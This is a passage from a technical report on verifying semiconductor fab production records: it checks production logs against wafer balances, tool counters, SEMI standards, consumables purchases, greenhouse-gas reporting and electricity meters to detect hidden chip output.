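Experiments with ordinary computers give some idea of how well people detect forged records. In *Controlled experiments in digital evidence tampering*, Freiling and Hösch (2018) asked graduate students to alter a disk image so that it looked as if someone had visited a website and downloaded pictures. The students then had to tell the forgeries from genuine images. None of the forgeries passed as an original, and detecting them took less work than making them.

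These forgers were adding evidence, whereas a fab that hides wafers usually has to remove it. *Prudent design principles for digital tampering experiments* (Schneider, Düsel and colleagues, 2022) reviews seven experiments, including two contests for teams of professionals. In the contest with added evidence, the teams caught 75 of 91 forgeries (82%) and wrongly accused 8 of 92 originals (9%). In the contest with removed evidence, they caught only 34 of 54 forgeries (63%) and wrongly accused 17 of 47 originals (36%), so an accusation was weak evidence of forgery.

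The two contests used different kinds of data, and in another experiment students caught 19 of 21 removals, so removal may not explain the whole difference. An examiner at a fab also has an advantage over these teams, because wafer counts have to add up and tools have known limits.

### The wafer balance

Some tests need only the log itself, without access to the database's files. Snodgrass and colleagues mention a simple one for banks, in which deposits minus withdrawals must equal the change in total balances. The equivalent for a fab is:

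wafers started = wafers shipped + wafers scrapped + change in work in progress

Suppose a fab's work in progress, the number of wafers still on the production line, rises from 12,000 at the beginning of March to 12,060 at the end. During the month the fab starts 5,000 wafers, ships 4,850 and scraps 90. The records balance because shipments, scrap and the increase in work in progress add up to the number of wafers started (4,850 + 90 + 60 = 5,000). If someone later deletes 100 wafers from the March shipments and changes nothing else, the sum falls to 4,900 and no longer matches the 5,000 wafers started.

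The examiner should calculate the balance separately for each product. Relabelling a wafer as another product between start and shipment does not change the total, but it leaves one product a wafer short and the other with one too many. The calculation also needs a separate line for wafers that engineers keep as samples, or an honest fab will fail the check.

The figure for work in progress should come from a list saved at the time, such as a weekly report. If the examiner recalculates it from an edited log, any wafer that started but never shipped will seem to still be on the line, and the balance will hold no matter what the forger changed.

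### What a wafer can't do

A wafer can't be in two tools at once, skip a required step or finish faster than the tool can run. If a recipe takes three minutes per wafer and the tool handles one wafer at a time, a lot of 25 needs at least 75 minutes, so an entry that shows the lot going in and coming out within 40 minutes must be wrong. A tool with several chambers working in parallel could finish the lot sooner.

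Skipped steps need more care because some are legitimate. Measurements are expensive, so a fab might measure only one lot in ten of a given product, according to Cortez. Engineers may also send one wafer ahead of its lot to check a process, and repeat steps on it if the result is bad. The examiner therefore needs the list of steps and the measurement rules that applied at the time. These rules can also help expose a deletion. If the fab measured every tenth lot, the log should show nine unmeasured lots between two measured ones. If it shows only eight, one may be missing.

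The limits on speed and location mainly help detect invented wafers, because the forger has to find time for the fake wafers on tools that were busy with real ones. Deleting wafers to hide output only makes the tools look less busy, so the wafer balance and the list of required steps are better tests for it.

Lot 4417, an invented example, starts with 25 wafers that must go through 400 steps. Before step 140, engineers move wafers 23 to 25 into a smaller lot, 4417-A, to try a different etching recipe, and merge the two lots back together after step 160. All 25 wafers ship. A year later, someone who wants to hide three wafers deletes every entry for 4417-A and changes the recorded shipment to 22.

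| Entry | Wafers in the true log | Wafers after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 25 | 25 |
| Steps 1 to 139 | 25 | 25 |
| Steps 140 to 160 | 22 in lot 4417, 3 in lot 4417-A | 22 |
| Steps 161 to 400 | 25 | 25 |
| Shipment | 25 | 22 |

The balance now fails, because 25 wafers started and 22 shipped, and the log shows none as scrapped or still on the line. Wafers 23 to 25 also break the rule about required steps, since they skip the 21 steps between step 139 and step 161.

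To repair this, the forger has to remove the three wafers from the start entry and from the other 379 steps, which means changing 1,137 wafer entries. Software can do that quickly, and lot 4417 then looks like an ordinary lot of 22 wafers and passes both tests. But on a tool that takes three minutes per wafer, the lot still spends 75 minutes, although 22 wafers need only 66. Nine extra minutes on one tool are weak evidence of forgery, but a delay matching the time for three extra wafers on every such tool would be hard to explain.

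### Digit and pattern tests

Benford's law, which auditors sometimes use to look for invented numbers, is a poor test for production logs. In many sets of figures that range from small to very large, such as invoices, about 30% of the numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% begin with 9. People who make up amounts often spread the first digits more evenly. But most figures in a production log stay within a narrow range, so even honest logs would fail the test. For example, oxide thicknesses close to 100 nanometres begin with 9 or 1, and the wafer count for a full lot of 25 always begins with 2.

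Last digits are a little more useful. If a gauge reads to a tenth of a nanometre and the readings vary by several nanometres, each last digit should appear about 10% of the time. Suppose a technician invents 500 readings and avoids endings that look too round, so 0 and 5 appear 30 times each and the other digits 55 times each. The chi-squared test squares the difference between each digit's count and the expected 50, divides it by 50 and adds up the results, which gives 20 here. Genuine readings would score that high less than 2% of the time. But an examiner who flagged every score that high would still get almost 20 false alarms from 1,000 gauges with genuine readings.

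Automated records make even this test unreliable. A gauge that rounds to the nearest 0.2 produces only even last digits without anyone cheating. A forger who had to invent thousands of readings would also use software, either to copy real readings from another lot or to generate random ones with the right average and spread. Neither method reproduces the digit patterns people create when they make up numbers. If the forger only deletes wafers from the log, all the remaining readings are genuine.

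Searching for patterns across many readings is more promising. Two lots with the same 50 thickness readings in the same order are almost certainly copies. Real readings also drift as a tool's parts wear, and they jump when a technician replaces those parts, which simple random numbers don't do. The fab adjusts some later steps to the measured thickness, so a forger who invents a thickness may also have to invent a matching polishing time.

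### A log that was false from the start

These tests all detect contradictions, and a forger who plans ahead can avoid creating any. Suppose the fab in the balance example actually started 5,100 wafers in March but ran 100 of them under a separate, hidden system. The official log contains only the other 5,000, so it balances. The hidden wafers leave no late entries, numbering gaps or deleted rows in it.

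A forger might even be able to create such a log afterwards. Snodgrass and colleagues point out that an intruder could rerun all the transactions with some changes and replace the original database with the result. If the forger did this on a computer with its clock set back, the new log could have plausible entry times and orderly numbers, and its files would never have contained the missing lots. A surviving backup could expose the replacement, but not a log that had left out the 100 wafers since March. The examiner would have to look for those wafers outside the log, beginning with the tools that processed them.

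## Checking the log against the tools' own counters

A wafer lot run under a hidden system still has to go through the same tools as any other lot, and the tools' counters rise with every wafer. Comparing those counters with the log takes simple arithmetic, but fabs also run many wafers that never become products, and toolmakers don't all count the same things.

### What tools count

SEMI's *New Standard, Specification for Equipment Generic Counter Model (EGCM)* (2015) reports that most tools count the wafers each module (a chamber or station inside the tool) has processed, and that chipmakers find the counts useful. It proposed a common standard because every toolmaker counted differently. SEMI aimed to approve the standard by October 2018, but the partial list of published standards in SEMI's *Information and Control* doesn't include one. An examiner therefore has to ask each toolmaker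 exactly what increases the count.

A lithography tool may count wafers, exposures (each printing of the pattern on one part of a wafer) and laser pulses. Cymer, which made lithography lasers, gives a rate of 1,000 to 6,000 pulses a second in its 2011 annual report (*Form 10-K*). A wafer that needs ten seconds of light at the highest rate adds 60,000 pulses to the total. The number of pulses per wafer varies with the recipe, so a pulse count is a rougher guide to output than a wafer count.

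Etching and deposition tools often count the hours their plasma power is on. Engineers call these RF hours, after the radio-frequency supply that drives the plasma. Fabs clean the chambers after a certain number of wafers or RF hours, as Applied Materials' *Tool Talk* explains, so they have a reason to keep these counts accurate.

Some tools record several counters alongside the wafer's ID. PHM Society's *PHM Data Challenge 2018* (2018) lists the fields in a dataset from ion mills, which etch wafers with a beam of ions. Each record gives the wafer, the recipe and the number of times the tool has run. It also includes three counters for parts that wear out, one for the grids that accelerate the ions and two for the shields that line the chamber.

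The run number is especially useful because an examiner can check it wafer by wafer. If two consecutive wafers in the log have run numbers 88,410 and 88,412, the log leaves out run 88,411. This check is much more precise than comparing monthly totals, but it depends on sensor records that many fabs keep for only a few months.

### Who can read and reset the counters

A counter is usually stored in the tool's own control computer, and sometimes also in a replaceable part such as a laser module. The fab can collect it automatically only if the toolmaker allows that. *Equipment Data is Valuable Only When it is Accessible* (Wang, Liu and colleagues) explains that toolmakers agree with each customer which data the customer's software can read. The rest may be visible only on the tool's screen or instrument panel, where the examiner has to photograph it.

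A single reading gives the total since the counter last started from zero. To find the rise over a given period, the examiner also needs an earlier reading, perhaps from a maintenance entry or a trace summary. Vendor engineers sometimes note readings during service visits, and toolmakers evidently collect some totals themselves. ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 says that the Dutch lithography toolmaker's customers had run more than 400,000 wafers on its newest type of scanner.

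Technicians normally reset a part's counter when they replace the part, so the fab's own staff need to be able to reset it. Lifetime totals are probably harder to change, and on some tools the maker may be the only one with the password. The examiner should ask who has had that access and whether the tool records each reset.

### How the SEMI standards connect the tool to the log

The tool's messages about each wafer, which follow SEMI's E90 standard, link the tool's counter to the MES. 3D InCites' *GEM and GEM300 Adoption* describes E90's family of standards as nearly universal in fabs that process silicon wafers. In Critical Manufacturing's *Sub Material Tracking E90*, the tool's start and finish messages trigger the matching entries in the MES.

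The log and the counter should therefore agree closely while the tool is connected. Deleting MES entries later doesn't change the counter, and disconnecting the tool from the MES to run a hidden lot doesn't stop it. The tool may also record that it was offline.

However, one pass in the log may not match one count on the tool's counter. SEMI's *Line Item Revision to E90-1224, Specification for Substrate Tracking* points out that a wafer visiting several modules in one tool stays "in process" throughout. If it goes through three chambers, the log may have one pass while the chambers' counters rise by three in total. Wafers can also be marked aborted, skipped or lost, and an aborted wafer may add to the counter without completing a pass. E90 has no suitable status for an interrupted wafer that engineers finish by hand. SEMI began work on both gaps in December 2025 and plans to approve the changes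 in June 2027, so past records will contain these ambiguities.

The E157 standard is a better match for a module's counter. According to SEMI, it covers the start and end of processing in each module, down to individual recipe steps, and links these events to the wafers and trace data. But not every fab will have these records. Cimetrix's *Industry News, Trends and Technology, and Standards Updates* says that most tools generate the necessary events, but everyday practice lags behind the standards.

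Another standard, E116, covers how a tool tracks its own time and that of its modules, without relying on input from operators or the host computer. In Critical Manufacturing's *E116 Process State Model*, the MES translates the tool's "busy" state into productive time, "idle" into standby and "blocked" into unscheduled downtime. Productive hours with no wafers in the log would strengthen suspicions raised by a counter reading. Some older tools may also have a history of such states under SEMI's E58 standard, which dates from 1997 and is now inactive.

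To line up these records, the examiner needs to know whether the clocks agreed. SEMI's E148 standard requires tools and factory computers to synchronise their clocks with NTP, a common internet protocol. PDF Solutions' *Introduction to the SEMI E148 Standard* adds that the host can query a tool for its time and synchronisation status. If the fab saved the responses, the examiner can correct for clocks that were wrong.

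### The counter balance

For a tool whose counter rises by one for each wafer, the balance over any period is:

rise in the counter = product passes + rework passes + test passes + conditioning passes + unexplained passes

| Term | What it means | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the counter | Last reading minus first reading, corrected for resets | The tool, or old maintenance entries and trace summaries |
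| Product passes | Planned passes of wafers meant for sale | The production log |
| Rework passes | Repeats of a step that went wrong | The production log, under a rework code |
| Test passes | Wafers that show whether the tool is working | The log if the fab tracks them, otherwise engineers' schedules and measurements |
| Conditioning passes | Blank wafers that bring a chamber back to its normal state after cleaning | Maintenance entries and the tool's recipe history |
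| Unexplained passes | Whatever remains | Subtraction |

Rework is common in lithography because a badly printed wafer is easy to fix. The fab washes off the light-sensitive coating, applies a new one and prints the pattern again, so a layer reworked once adds two passes to the counter.

Conditioning matters more for plasma tools. By-products build up on the chamber walls and would eventually flake off onto the wafers, according to the patent *Plasma chamber conditioning*, so technicians have to clean the walls. The bare walls then affect the plasma differently, and the fab runs blank wafers until the results settle. The fab has little reason to track those wafers as carefully as the ones it sells, so their count is the least reliable figure in the balance, and a dishonest fab could use it to explain away a mismatch.

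The number of unexplained passes is negative when the log lists more passes than the tool's counter shows. If nobody reset the counter, the log may include invented wafers.

### A lithography tool with 15,000 extra passes

Suppose a lithography tool's counter reads 3,410,000 on 1 March and 3,650,000 at the same time on 30 April. It has risen by 240,000 in 60 days. The production log shows 216,000 product passes and 9,000 rework and test passes, and this tool needs no conditioning wafers:

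240,000 − 216,000 − 9,000 = 15,000 unexplained passes

If each wafer visits the tool five times, 15,000 passes are equivalent to 3,000 wafers. The declared product passes are equivalent to 43,200 wafers, so the hidden output could be about 7% of the declared output.

The examiner should first check that the tool could have processed that many wafers. A rise of 240,000 in 60 days averages 167 an hour. ASML rates one of its scanners at 160 wafers an hour and its successor at 230. The older model could make at most 230,400 passes in 60 days, so on that tool the counter must include something other than wafers. The newer model would need 1,043 hours, or 72% of the 60 days, which is believable. If the extra passes are real, the tool's busy time per logged pass should be about 7% longer than on similar tools.

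The next problem is that the 9,000 rework and test passes may be an undercount, because the fab may not have recorded every test wafer. They are only 3.75% of the total. The table shows how the answer changes with their true share.

| True share of rework and test passes | Rework and test passes | Unexplained passes | Equivalent wafers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.75%, as logged | 9,000 | 15,000 | 3,000 |
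| 5% | 12,000 | 12,000 | 2,400 |
| 7% | 16,800 | 7,200 | 1,440 |
| 10% | 24,000 | 0 | 0 |

If the fab says that unlogged tests explain the whole discrepancy, it is claiming 250 extra test passes a day, or ten full lots. Engineers run test wafers to measure the result, so most of those passes should have left readings in the measurement tools. The examiner can also check other lithography tools of the same model. If rework and test passes make up 4% to 6% of the total on those tools, this tool probably made between 9,600 and 14,400 such passes, which leaves 1,920 to 2,880 wafers unexplained.

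Because of that range, one counter is also of little use for detecting small amounts of hidden output. A fab hiding 2% of this tool's output would hide 864 wafers, which make 4,320 passes. Raising the share of rework and test passes from 4% to 6% would add 4,800 passes, so ordinary variation could account for all the passes made by the hidden wafers.

The number of visits is uncertain too, because nobody knows the route of a wafer that isn't in the log. The 15,000 passes would be 5,000 wafers at three visits per wafer, or 1,875 at eight. A chip needs 30 to 50 printed layers in total, according to Cymer's 2011 report. Fabs often share the work on a layer among several identical tools, in which case the examiner should add up the counters of the whole group and use the number of visits to the group.

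### What can break the comparison

Resets are the most common problem. Suppose a count of wafers since the last clean starts at 1,200, reaches 5,000 before a technician resets it, and ends at 800. The tool processed 3,800 wafers before the reset and 800 after it, for a total of 4,600. The examiner can't calculate that total without the reading of 5,000.

Estimating the missing reading from the usual cleaning interval is risky because the interval can change. SPTS's *Skyworks case study* (2021) describes how engineers raised the average time between cleans for an etching process from 200 RF hours to between 550 and 600. An examiner who found six cleans and assumed 200 hours for each would estimate 1,200 hours of plasma, but the chamber could have run for 3,300.

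Other counters on the same tool can help check the log. *Prognostics and Health Management of Wafer Chemical-Mechanical Polishing System using Autoencoder* (Lim and Dutta, 2025) analyses polishing data that has separate measures of use for six components, including the membrane, the dresser and the polishing table. If technicians replace these parts at different times, each replacement should reset that part's count to zero while the other five continue.

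Replacing a whole module causes a similar break. If the module stores the count, the count leaves the fab with the old module, and a refurbished replacement may arrive with a count from its previous use. Cymer sold some new laser modules at a lower price to customers who returned the old ones, so a missing module isn't suspicious in itself. The examiner needs each module's serial number and its count on the day of the exchange.

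Reinstalling the software may set a counter to zero or restore an old value from a backup. An upgrade can also change what the counter means, and Wang and colleagues warn that toolmakers sometimes change the structure or meaning of data without telling the user. A counter that rose once per wafer might then rise once per module. The examiner can spot this by dividing the counter's daily rise by the number of passes logged that day. If the ratio jumps from 1.04 to 2.08 on the day of an upgrade and stays there, the new software is a far better explanation than a doubling of output.

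Some counters include dry runs, in which the tool runs without a wafer, for example after a repair. Plasma hours are particularly prone to including time without a wafer because fabs also clean chambers with plasma. Plasma-Therm's *Chamber Cleaning* gives the example of running an oxygen plasma for 20 to 30 minutes after every ten hours of processing. That adds 3% to 5% to the hours, more than a fab hiding 2% of its wafers would add.

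Subtracting the scheduled cleaning time isn't quite reliable, because the tool may not follow the schedule. Davis's *Tracking Clean Recipes Using FabGuard Equipment Performance Indicators* describes a cleaning recipe that sometimes failed to run for no known reason. The tool sent an event whenever the recipe started, and counting those events gives a better estimate of cleaning time than the schedule does.

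Clock drift has little effect on the total count of passes. Li and Van Eck (2004), in *Semiconductor Factory and Equipment Clock Synchronization for e-Manufacturing*, reported that ordinary computer clocks could drift by minutes a day, and that one toolmaker had seen delays of up to two minutes in the time stamps within a single tool. If the lithography tool's clock gained three minutes a day for 60 days, uncorrected, it would end up three hours fast. The count would then be off by about 500 passes, or 0.2% of the total. But with a clock three hours off, the examiner could easily match a pass to the wrong lot, which would ruin the wafer-by-wafer check unless the examiner used the run numbers to put the passes in order.

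Batch tools have a different weakness. A furnace may process 100 wafers at once, and its run counter rises by one whether the slots hold products or the dummy wafers that fabs use to fill empty places. A forger could put a hidden lot in 25 of those slots without adding a run. The E90 messages may not reveal the lot, because SEMI has found that the standard has no event for reporting to the host where a wafer has gone when it joins a batch.

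### Comparing many tools along one route

A hidden wafer that yields working chips has to go through lithography, etching, polishing, cleaning and the rest of its route, adding to each tool's counter in proportion to the number of visits. Test wafers usually add to only some of these counters, because engineers checking a lithography tool have no reason to send the wafer through the polishers as well.

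Suppose the examiner calculates the balance for four kinds of tool over the same 60 days. The table shows two possible results, both starting from the 15,000 unexplained passes in lithography.

| Tools | Visits per wafer | Hidden production: unexplained passes | Equivalent wafers | Lithography problem: unexplained passes | Equivalent wafers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography | 5 | 15,000 | 3,000 | 15,000 | 3,000 |
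| Etching | 8 | 25,600 | 3,200 | 1,600 | 200 |
| Polishing | 6 | 16,800 | 2,800 | −600 | −100 |
| Cleaning | 12 | 37,200 | 3,100 | 2,400 | 200 |

If the fab hid about 3,000 wafers, the examiner gets roughly that number from all four kinds of tool by dividing each one's unlogged passes by the number of visits a wafer makes to it. Unlogged tests would produce the same result only if four teams of engineers had omitted test passes in almost exactly the proportions of the product's route. It is much more likely that the same wafers went through all the tools. There could still be an innocent explanation, because a fab may run development lots through the whole route and track them in a separate system. The fab would then have to show what happened to the 3,000 wafers.

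If the etching, polishing and cleaning tools agree with the log to within 200 wafers, the cause of the extra lithography passes is almost certainly confined to lithography. The examiner should look for unlogged tests, a software upgrade or a misread counter before suspecting hidden chips, because lithography alone does not produce chips. A forger who knew this could try to lower the other counters, or etch and polish the wafers on undeclared tools.

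A mismatch on only part of the route can also be informative. Extra passes on only the early tools might come from experiments that engineers stopped partway, or from wafers that the owner sent to another fab to finish. Extra passes on only the late tools might come from unfinished wafers brought in from elsewhere. In either case, wafers must have entered or left the building between two steps, so the examiner knows which shipping records to ask for.

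Relabelling leaves a different pattern because it changes the logged route but not the number of wafers. Suppose an AI chip visits the most advanced lithography tools 20 times and an ordinary processor visits them 12 times. If the fab logs 500 wafers of the AI chip as the ordinary processor, the counters on those tools will show 4,000 more passes than the log implies, while counters on tools that both products visit equally often will match the log. This pattern looks like the local lithography problem in the table, so the examiner would also need to check recipes or masks before ruling out a false product code.

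When all the counters agree with the log, the fab may be honest, or someone may have lowered every counter to match. Lowering them all would require changing hundreds of tools from different makers, each with its own software and passwords, and keeping their part counters, run numbers and busy hours consistent. The falsification could still be exposed if a vendor's engineer had written down one of the original readings.

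## Checking the log against purchases, utility meters and vendor service records

A fab can lower a tool counter on its own premises, but it would need help from other companies to change the records they hold, such as a wafer supplier's invoices, an electricity company's meter readings or a toolmaker's service reports. These companies don't keep their records to count wafers, so the examiner has to convert kilograms of gas, kilowatt-hours and repair dates into wafer counts, and each conversion adds errors.

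### The consumables balance

An invoice gives the product, the quantity, the price and usually the delivery date. The fab and the supplier both keep a copy, the haulier has its own delivery note, and customs has an entry if the goods crossed a border. Wasil and colleagues suggest that governments use customs data to track raw materials as well as AI hardware. Customs data could help check a fab's purchases of imported blank wafers, but it would not cover wafers bought domestically.

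The invoice shows when the material arrived, not when the fab used it. To work out how much the fab used over a period, the examiner also needs to know the stock at both ends:

use = opening stock + deliveries − closing stock − waste

Waste means anything the fab threw away, returned or let expire. If the fab counts its stock only once a year, the balance gives only a yearly figure, even if deliveries arrive daily.

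### Blank wafers

Each production start uses exactly one blank wafer, so blank wafers are the easiest purchase to convert. The main complication is test wafers. Fabs use many of them, and they can have a used one stripped and polished so that it can serve as a test wafer again, which the industry calls reclaiming. The number of new blanks that the log implies is therefore:

new blanks used = production starts + test wafers used − reclaimed wafers reused

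The table works through one year at an imaginary fab that declares 5,000 starts a month.

| Item | Wafers |
|---|---|
| Opening stock | 8,000 |
| Deliveries | + 78,000 |
| Closing stock | − 9,000 |
| Blanks broken or returned | − 500 |
| **New blanks used, from purchases** | **76,500** |
| Production starts in the log | 60,000 |
| Test wafers used | + 30,000 |
| Reclaimed wafers reused | − 15,000 |
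| **New blanks used, from the log** | **75,000** |
| **Residual** | **1,500** |

If the 1,500 unexplained blanks became products, the hidden output is 2.5% of the declared output. But if the fab reused 13,500 reclaimed wafers instead of 15,000, no blanks are unexplained. Invoices can settle the question if the fab sends its wafers to another company for reclaiming, but if it reclaims them itself, the only records are its own.

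The examiner can avoid part of this problem by calculating the balance for product-grade wafers alone. Suppliers sell blank wafers for products and cheaper ones for tests, and invoices list the two grades separately. Counting only the product grade leaves out most test wafers and nearly all reclaimed ones. The examiner still has to allow for engineers who run tests on product-grade wafers, and this check would miss hidden chips made on the cheaper ones.

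If the supplier engraved an identification code on each blank wafer and kept a list of the codes it delivered, the examiner can look for each code in the production log, the test records, the scrap records and the storeroom. The fab has to account for any wafer whose code appears in none of them. This check is much more precise than a yearly balance because it traces individual wafers, and unlike the audits that start from recorded chips, it can find a wafer that the fab never logged.

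### Photoresist, gases and slurry

Other materials are harder to convert because a wafer uses them many times. *How AI Chips Are Made*, a guide from the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes the steps that use them. To print a pattern, the fab coats the wafer with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical, and exposes it to light through a mask. The fab then etches away the uncovered material. Where the surface has to be flat, it polishes the wafer with a chemical slurry. These steps repeat for layer after layer.

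| Material | What its use follows | What spoils the conversion |
|---|---|---|
| Photoresist | Number of coatings | Rework, changes in the amount per coating, expired bottles |
| Etching and deposition gases | Time and flow in each recipe | Different products, test wafers, recipe changes |
| Chamber-cleaning gases | Number and length of cleans | Changes to the cleaning schedule |
| Polishing slurry | Polishing time | Flow rate, dilution, slurry used while preparing the pads |

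A small process change can make it inaccurate to estimate wafer output from photoresist use. If the 60,000 wafers in the example each receive 15 coatings of a particular resist, at 2 millilitres a coating, the fab should use 1,800 litres a year. Making another 2% of wafers off the record would take 36 litres more. If an engineer cut each coating to 1.9 millilitres to save money, the recorded wafers would need 90 litres less, which is more than enough to hide the extra use.

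In principle, these materials can also expose relabelling. If 500 wafers of an AI chip each needed eight more coatings than the processor named in the log, they would use an extra 8 litres. That is less than half a percent of the year's total, so the examiner would need to know the true amount per coating very precisely. The comparison works better for a material that only the AI chip uses, because any purchase beyond the declared need is unexpected.

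### The gas accounts that US fabs keep

American fabs already have to keep a consumables balance for one group of materials. Many etching and cleaning gases are powerful greenhouse gases, and a federal reporting rule covers them. *§ 98.94 Monitoring and QA/QC requirements*, in the US government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), sets out how fabs must check their figures.

Each year's opening stock has to equal the previous year's closing stock, so gas can't disappear from the records between two reports. Containers in use at the end of the year count as full. This overstates the stock, but the next year's opening figure contains the same error, so most of it cancels over several years. Fabs also change containers before they are empty, and normally assume that a fixed share of the gas remains. For most containers, if the change happens more than 20% away from the normal change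 point, they have to weigh the container or measure its pressure instead.

The rule also requires a fab that doesn't measure the gas going to each process to divide its consumption among processes with a model based on something it can count, such as wafer starts or wafer passes. The fab must then compare modelled and actual use of its main fluorinated gas over at least 30 days, and the two may differ by at most 20% of actual use.

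That 20% tolerance is much too wide for finding hidden output. If the model were otherwise perfect and the fab made 10% more wafers than it logged, the log would account for 100 of every 110 kilograms of gas. The difference is about 9%, so the fab would pass. To reach the limit, it would have to hide output equal to about 25% of what it declared. A fab with stable recipes may have a far more accurate model than the law requires, so an examiner should ask for the model's results from past years before deciding how much weight to give the gas comparison.

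The same rule also requires fabs to report a more useful figure, their annual production measured as the surface area of the wafers, according to eCFR. For 60,000 wafers with a diameter of 300 millimetres, that is about 4,240 square metres. If the fab later deleted 2% of its lots from the log, the log's total would be about 85 square metres less than the area reported to the regulator. Because the fab reports the figure itself, this check can expose later edits but not wafers that the fab hid from the beginning.

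This source of data may not last. In September 2025, the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed ending reporting for 46 source categories after the 2024 reporting year (EPA, 2026). According to Manufacturing Dive, only petroleum and natural gas systems would still have to report, so chip fabs could stop. The monitoring requirements were still in the regulations in mid-July 2026.

### How stockpiles imitate and mask hidden output

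A fab that expects export controls has a reason to buy materials early. Without stock counts, this stockpiling looks just like hidden production. Conversely, a dishonest fab can make hidden wafers from blanks it bought years before. The table compares the two cases over one year, leaving out test wafers for simplicity.

| | Honest fab building a stockpile | Dishonest fab using one up |
|---|---|---|
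| Deliveries | 66,000 | 60,000 |
| Starts in the log | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Actual starts | 60,000 | 66,000 |
| Change in stock | + 6,000 | − 6,000 |
| Hidden output that deliveries suggest | 6,000 | 0 |
| Actual hidden output | 0 | 6,000 |

An examiner who relied only on deliveries would accuse the honest fab and clear the dishonest one. Counting today's stock helps, but the examiner has to get past stock levels from old records. The best of these are probably the year-end counts that the fab's financial auditors checked.

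Checking a longer period also helps, because a stockpile can be used only once. An error of 6,000 blanks is 10% of one year's declared starts but only 2% of five years' starts. If the fab had hidden extra starts equal to 10% of its declared starts in each of the five years, it would have needed 30,000 extra blanks, far more than the stockpile held. Photoresist purchases are another check, because resist has a limited shelf life and a fab can't store many years' worth of it. A fab that used up old blanks would still have had to buy fresh resist for them.

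A fab can also buy through another company. Wasil and colleagues list shell corporations among the ways to evade financial monitoring. A large manufacturer could more simply have blanks delivered to a sister fab and move them later. The examiner should ask suppliers about deliveries to every company in the group, and compare the group's total purchases with the production of all its fabs.

### Why the electricity meter responds weakly

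Electricity companies often record a large customer's use at least once an hour and use the readings for billing. The readings are accurate, and the fab can't easily change them. But most of a fab's electricity use depends little on how many wafers it processes.

Cleanrooms need constant temperature, humidity and air flow. *Global virtual factory simulation for energy efficiency* (2023) counts the energy for this as fixed, because it depends on how long the fab operates, not its output. Tools also draw power while they wait. Ehm, Ismail and colleagues (2024), in *Simulation for an Energy-Efficient Semiconductor Manufacturing Network*, describe a standby state called "warm steel", in which tools stay ready to process wafers. Restoring the right conditions after a full shutdown can take up to a week, so fabs have good reason to leave their tools on.

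Hopf, Ismail and colleagues (2022), in *Energy-Efficient Semiconductor Manufacturing*, express this as a fixed amount plus an amount that rises in a straight line with output:

E = F × Emax + (1 − F) × Emax × U

E is the electricity used, Emax is what the fab would use at full capacity, F is the fixed share of Emax, and U is the share of capacity in use.

A fab's declared output might require 100 units of electricity, of which 65 are fixed and 35 vary with output. If the fab secretly made another 10%, the variable part would rise to 38.5 units and the total to 103.5, an increase of only 3.5%. Another 2% would raise electricity use by 0.7%.

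A fixed share of 65% is close to one measured figure. In Ehm and colleagues' study of a fab owned by the German chipmaker Infineon, infrastructure such as the cleanroom used 66% of the energy and production equipment used 34%. But some of the equipment's energy is also fixed, because it draws standby power. Experts at the company used to assume that the total fixed share was 70%, while the researchers' model gave about 90%. SEMI's figure for equipment is higher, at up to 44% of a typical fab's electricity, which is a generous upper limit on the variable share.

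| Assumption | Variable share | Effect of 10% hidden output | Effect of 2% hidden output |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equipment energy is variable, at SEMI's highest figure | 44% | 4.4% | 0.88% |
| 65% is fixed | 35% | 3.5% | 0.7% |
| Infineon's old rule of thumb | 30% | 3% | 0.6% |
| Ehm and colleagues' model | 10% | 1% | 0.2% |

The 90% figure comes from a simulation of two simplified products that used partly synthetic data, so it may not apply to a fab making AI chips. But idle tools use some power, so 10% hidden output probably raises energy use by closer to 1% than 4.4%. The increase is also smaller at a fab running below capacity. If F is 65% and the fab runs at 80% of capacity, fixed energy makes up 70% of actual use, and 10% hidden output raises the total by only 3%.

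### Other reasons for a change in electricity use

Ordinary efficiency improvements can easily hide an effect this small. The consulting firm McKinsey found that most exhaust systems in the fabs it analysed moved 20% to 50% more air than the equipment needed. Correcting this could cut a fab's total electricity bill by 4% to 9%. A fab that made the correction in the month it began hiding 10% of its output could have a lower bill than before.

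Changes to the tools have similar effects. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Saving Energy In The Fab*, one controller can cut the running costs of vacuum pumps and exhaust treatment by up to 10%, even in a busy fab. The article also describes SEMI's E167 standard, under which the factory's software signals how long a tool will be idle so that the tool can save power. Saving power during idle time would make the meter more useful, because a larger share of electricity use would depend on whether tools were working. However, the examiner would need separate conversions for the periods before and after the change.

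Ehm and colleagues found that the number of wafers rose slightly while the fab's total energy use fell slightly, both in their simulation and in the real data. They think this happened because the fixed part of the fab's energy use became more efficient. Anyone who had estimated output from that fab's electricity use would have wrongly concluded that production was falling.

A change in product mix can also look like a change in output. In the model, one product needed 32.5 kilowatt-hours of variable energy per wafer and the other 45.7. The first product made up 59% of the wafers. If its share fell to 49% and the total number of wafers stayed the same, variable energy use would rise by about 3.5%, just as if the fab had made 3.5% more wafers of the original mix.

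An examiner can roughly estimate the smallest hidden share of output detectable from the electricity meter by dividing the unexplained share of electricity use by the share that varies with output. If weather, efficiency improvements and product changes leave 2% of electricity use unexplained and 35% varies with output, the examiner could notice hidden output of about 6%. If only 10% varies with output, the hidden output would have to be about 20% to be noticeable.

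### Calibrating the meter

An examiner could plot each month's electricity use against the logged output to estimate how much is fixed and how much varies with output. But the log used for this calibration may itself be false. If a fab always made 11 wafers for every 10 in its log, the estimated variable energy per logged wafer would be 10% too high, and every month's electricity use would still match the log. The same problem affects gases and other materials if the examiner works out their use per wafer from the log.

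Figures from another fab are unlikely to show how much electricity this fab uses per wafer. *Fab Energy Analysis* found that the least efficient fab in its data used more than five times as much electricity per unit of production as the most efficient, with a standard deviation of 45% of the mean. A better option is to run the fab under observation for a month or two, count the wafers independently, and measure how electricity use changes with output. The result applies to earlier years only to the extent that the tools and recipes were the same.

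Meters on individual tools would help much more, but they are rare. Hopf and colleagues report that companies often know only how much energy an entire building uses. The utility may have only a combined total if one meter serves several buildings. Its records also won't include electricity that the fab generates itself, so the examiner should look for generators and solar panels on the site and ask for their fuel and output records.

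A cleanroom uses so much power even when it makes nothing that a running one is easy to notice. If a fab declares that a building was closed for refitting from March to June, but the building's meter shows nearly its normal load throughout, the discrepancy needs a good explanation. The meter is therefore better at revealing an undeclared production area than a few extra wafers in a declared one. Wasil and colleagues expect that coarse energy measurements at data centres may reveal only large violations, and the problem is worse at a fab because the fixed load obscures small changes in output.

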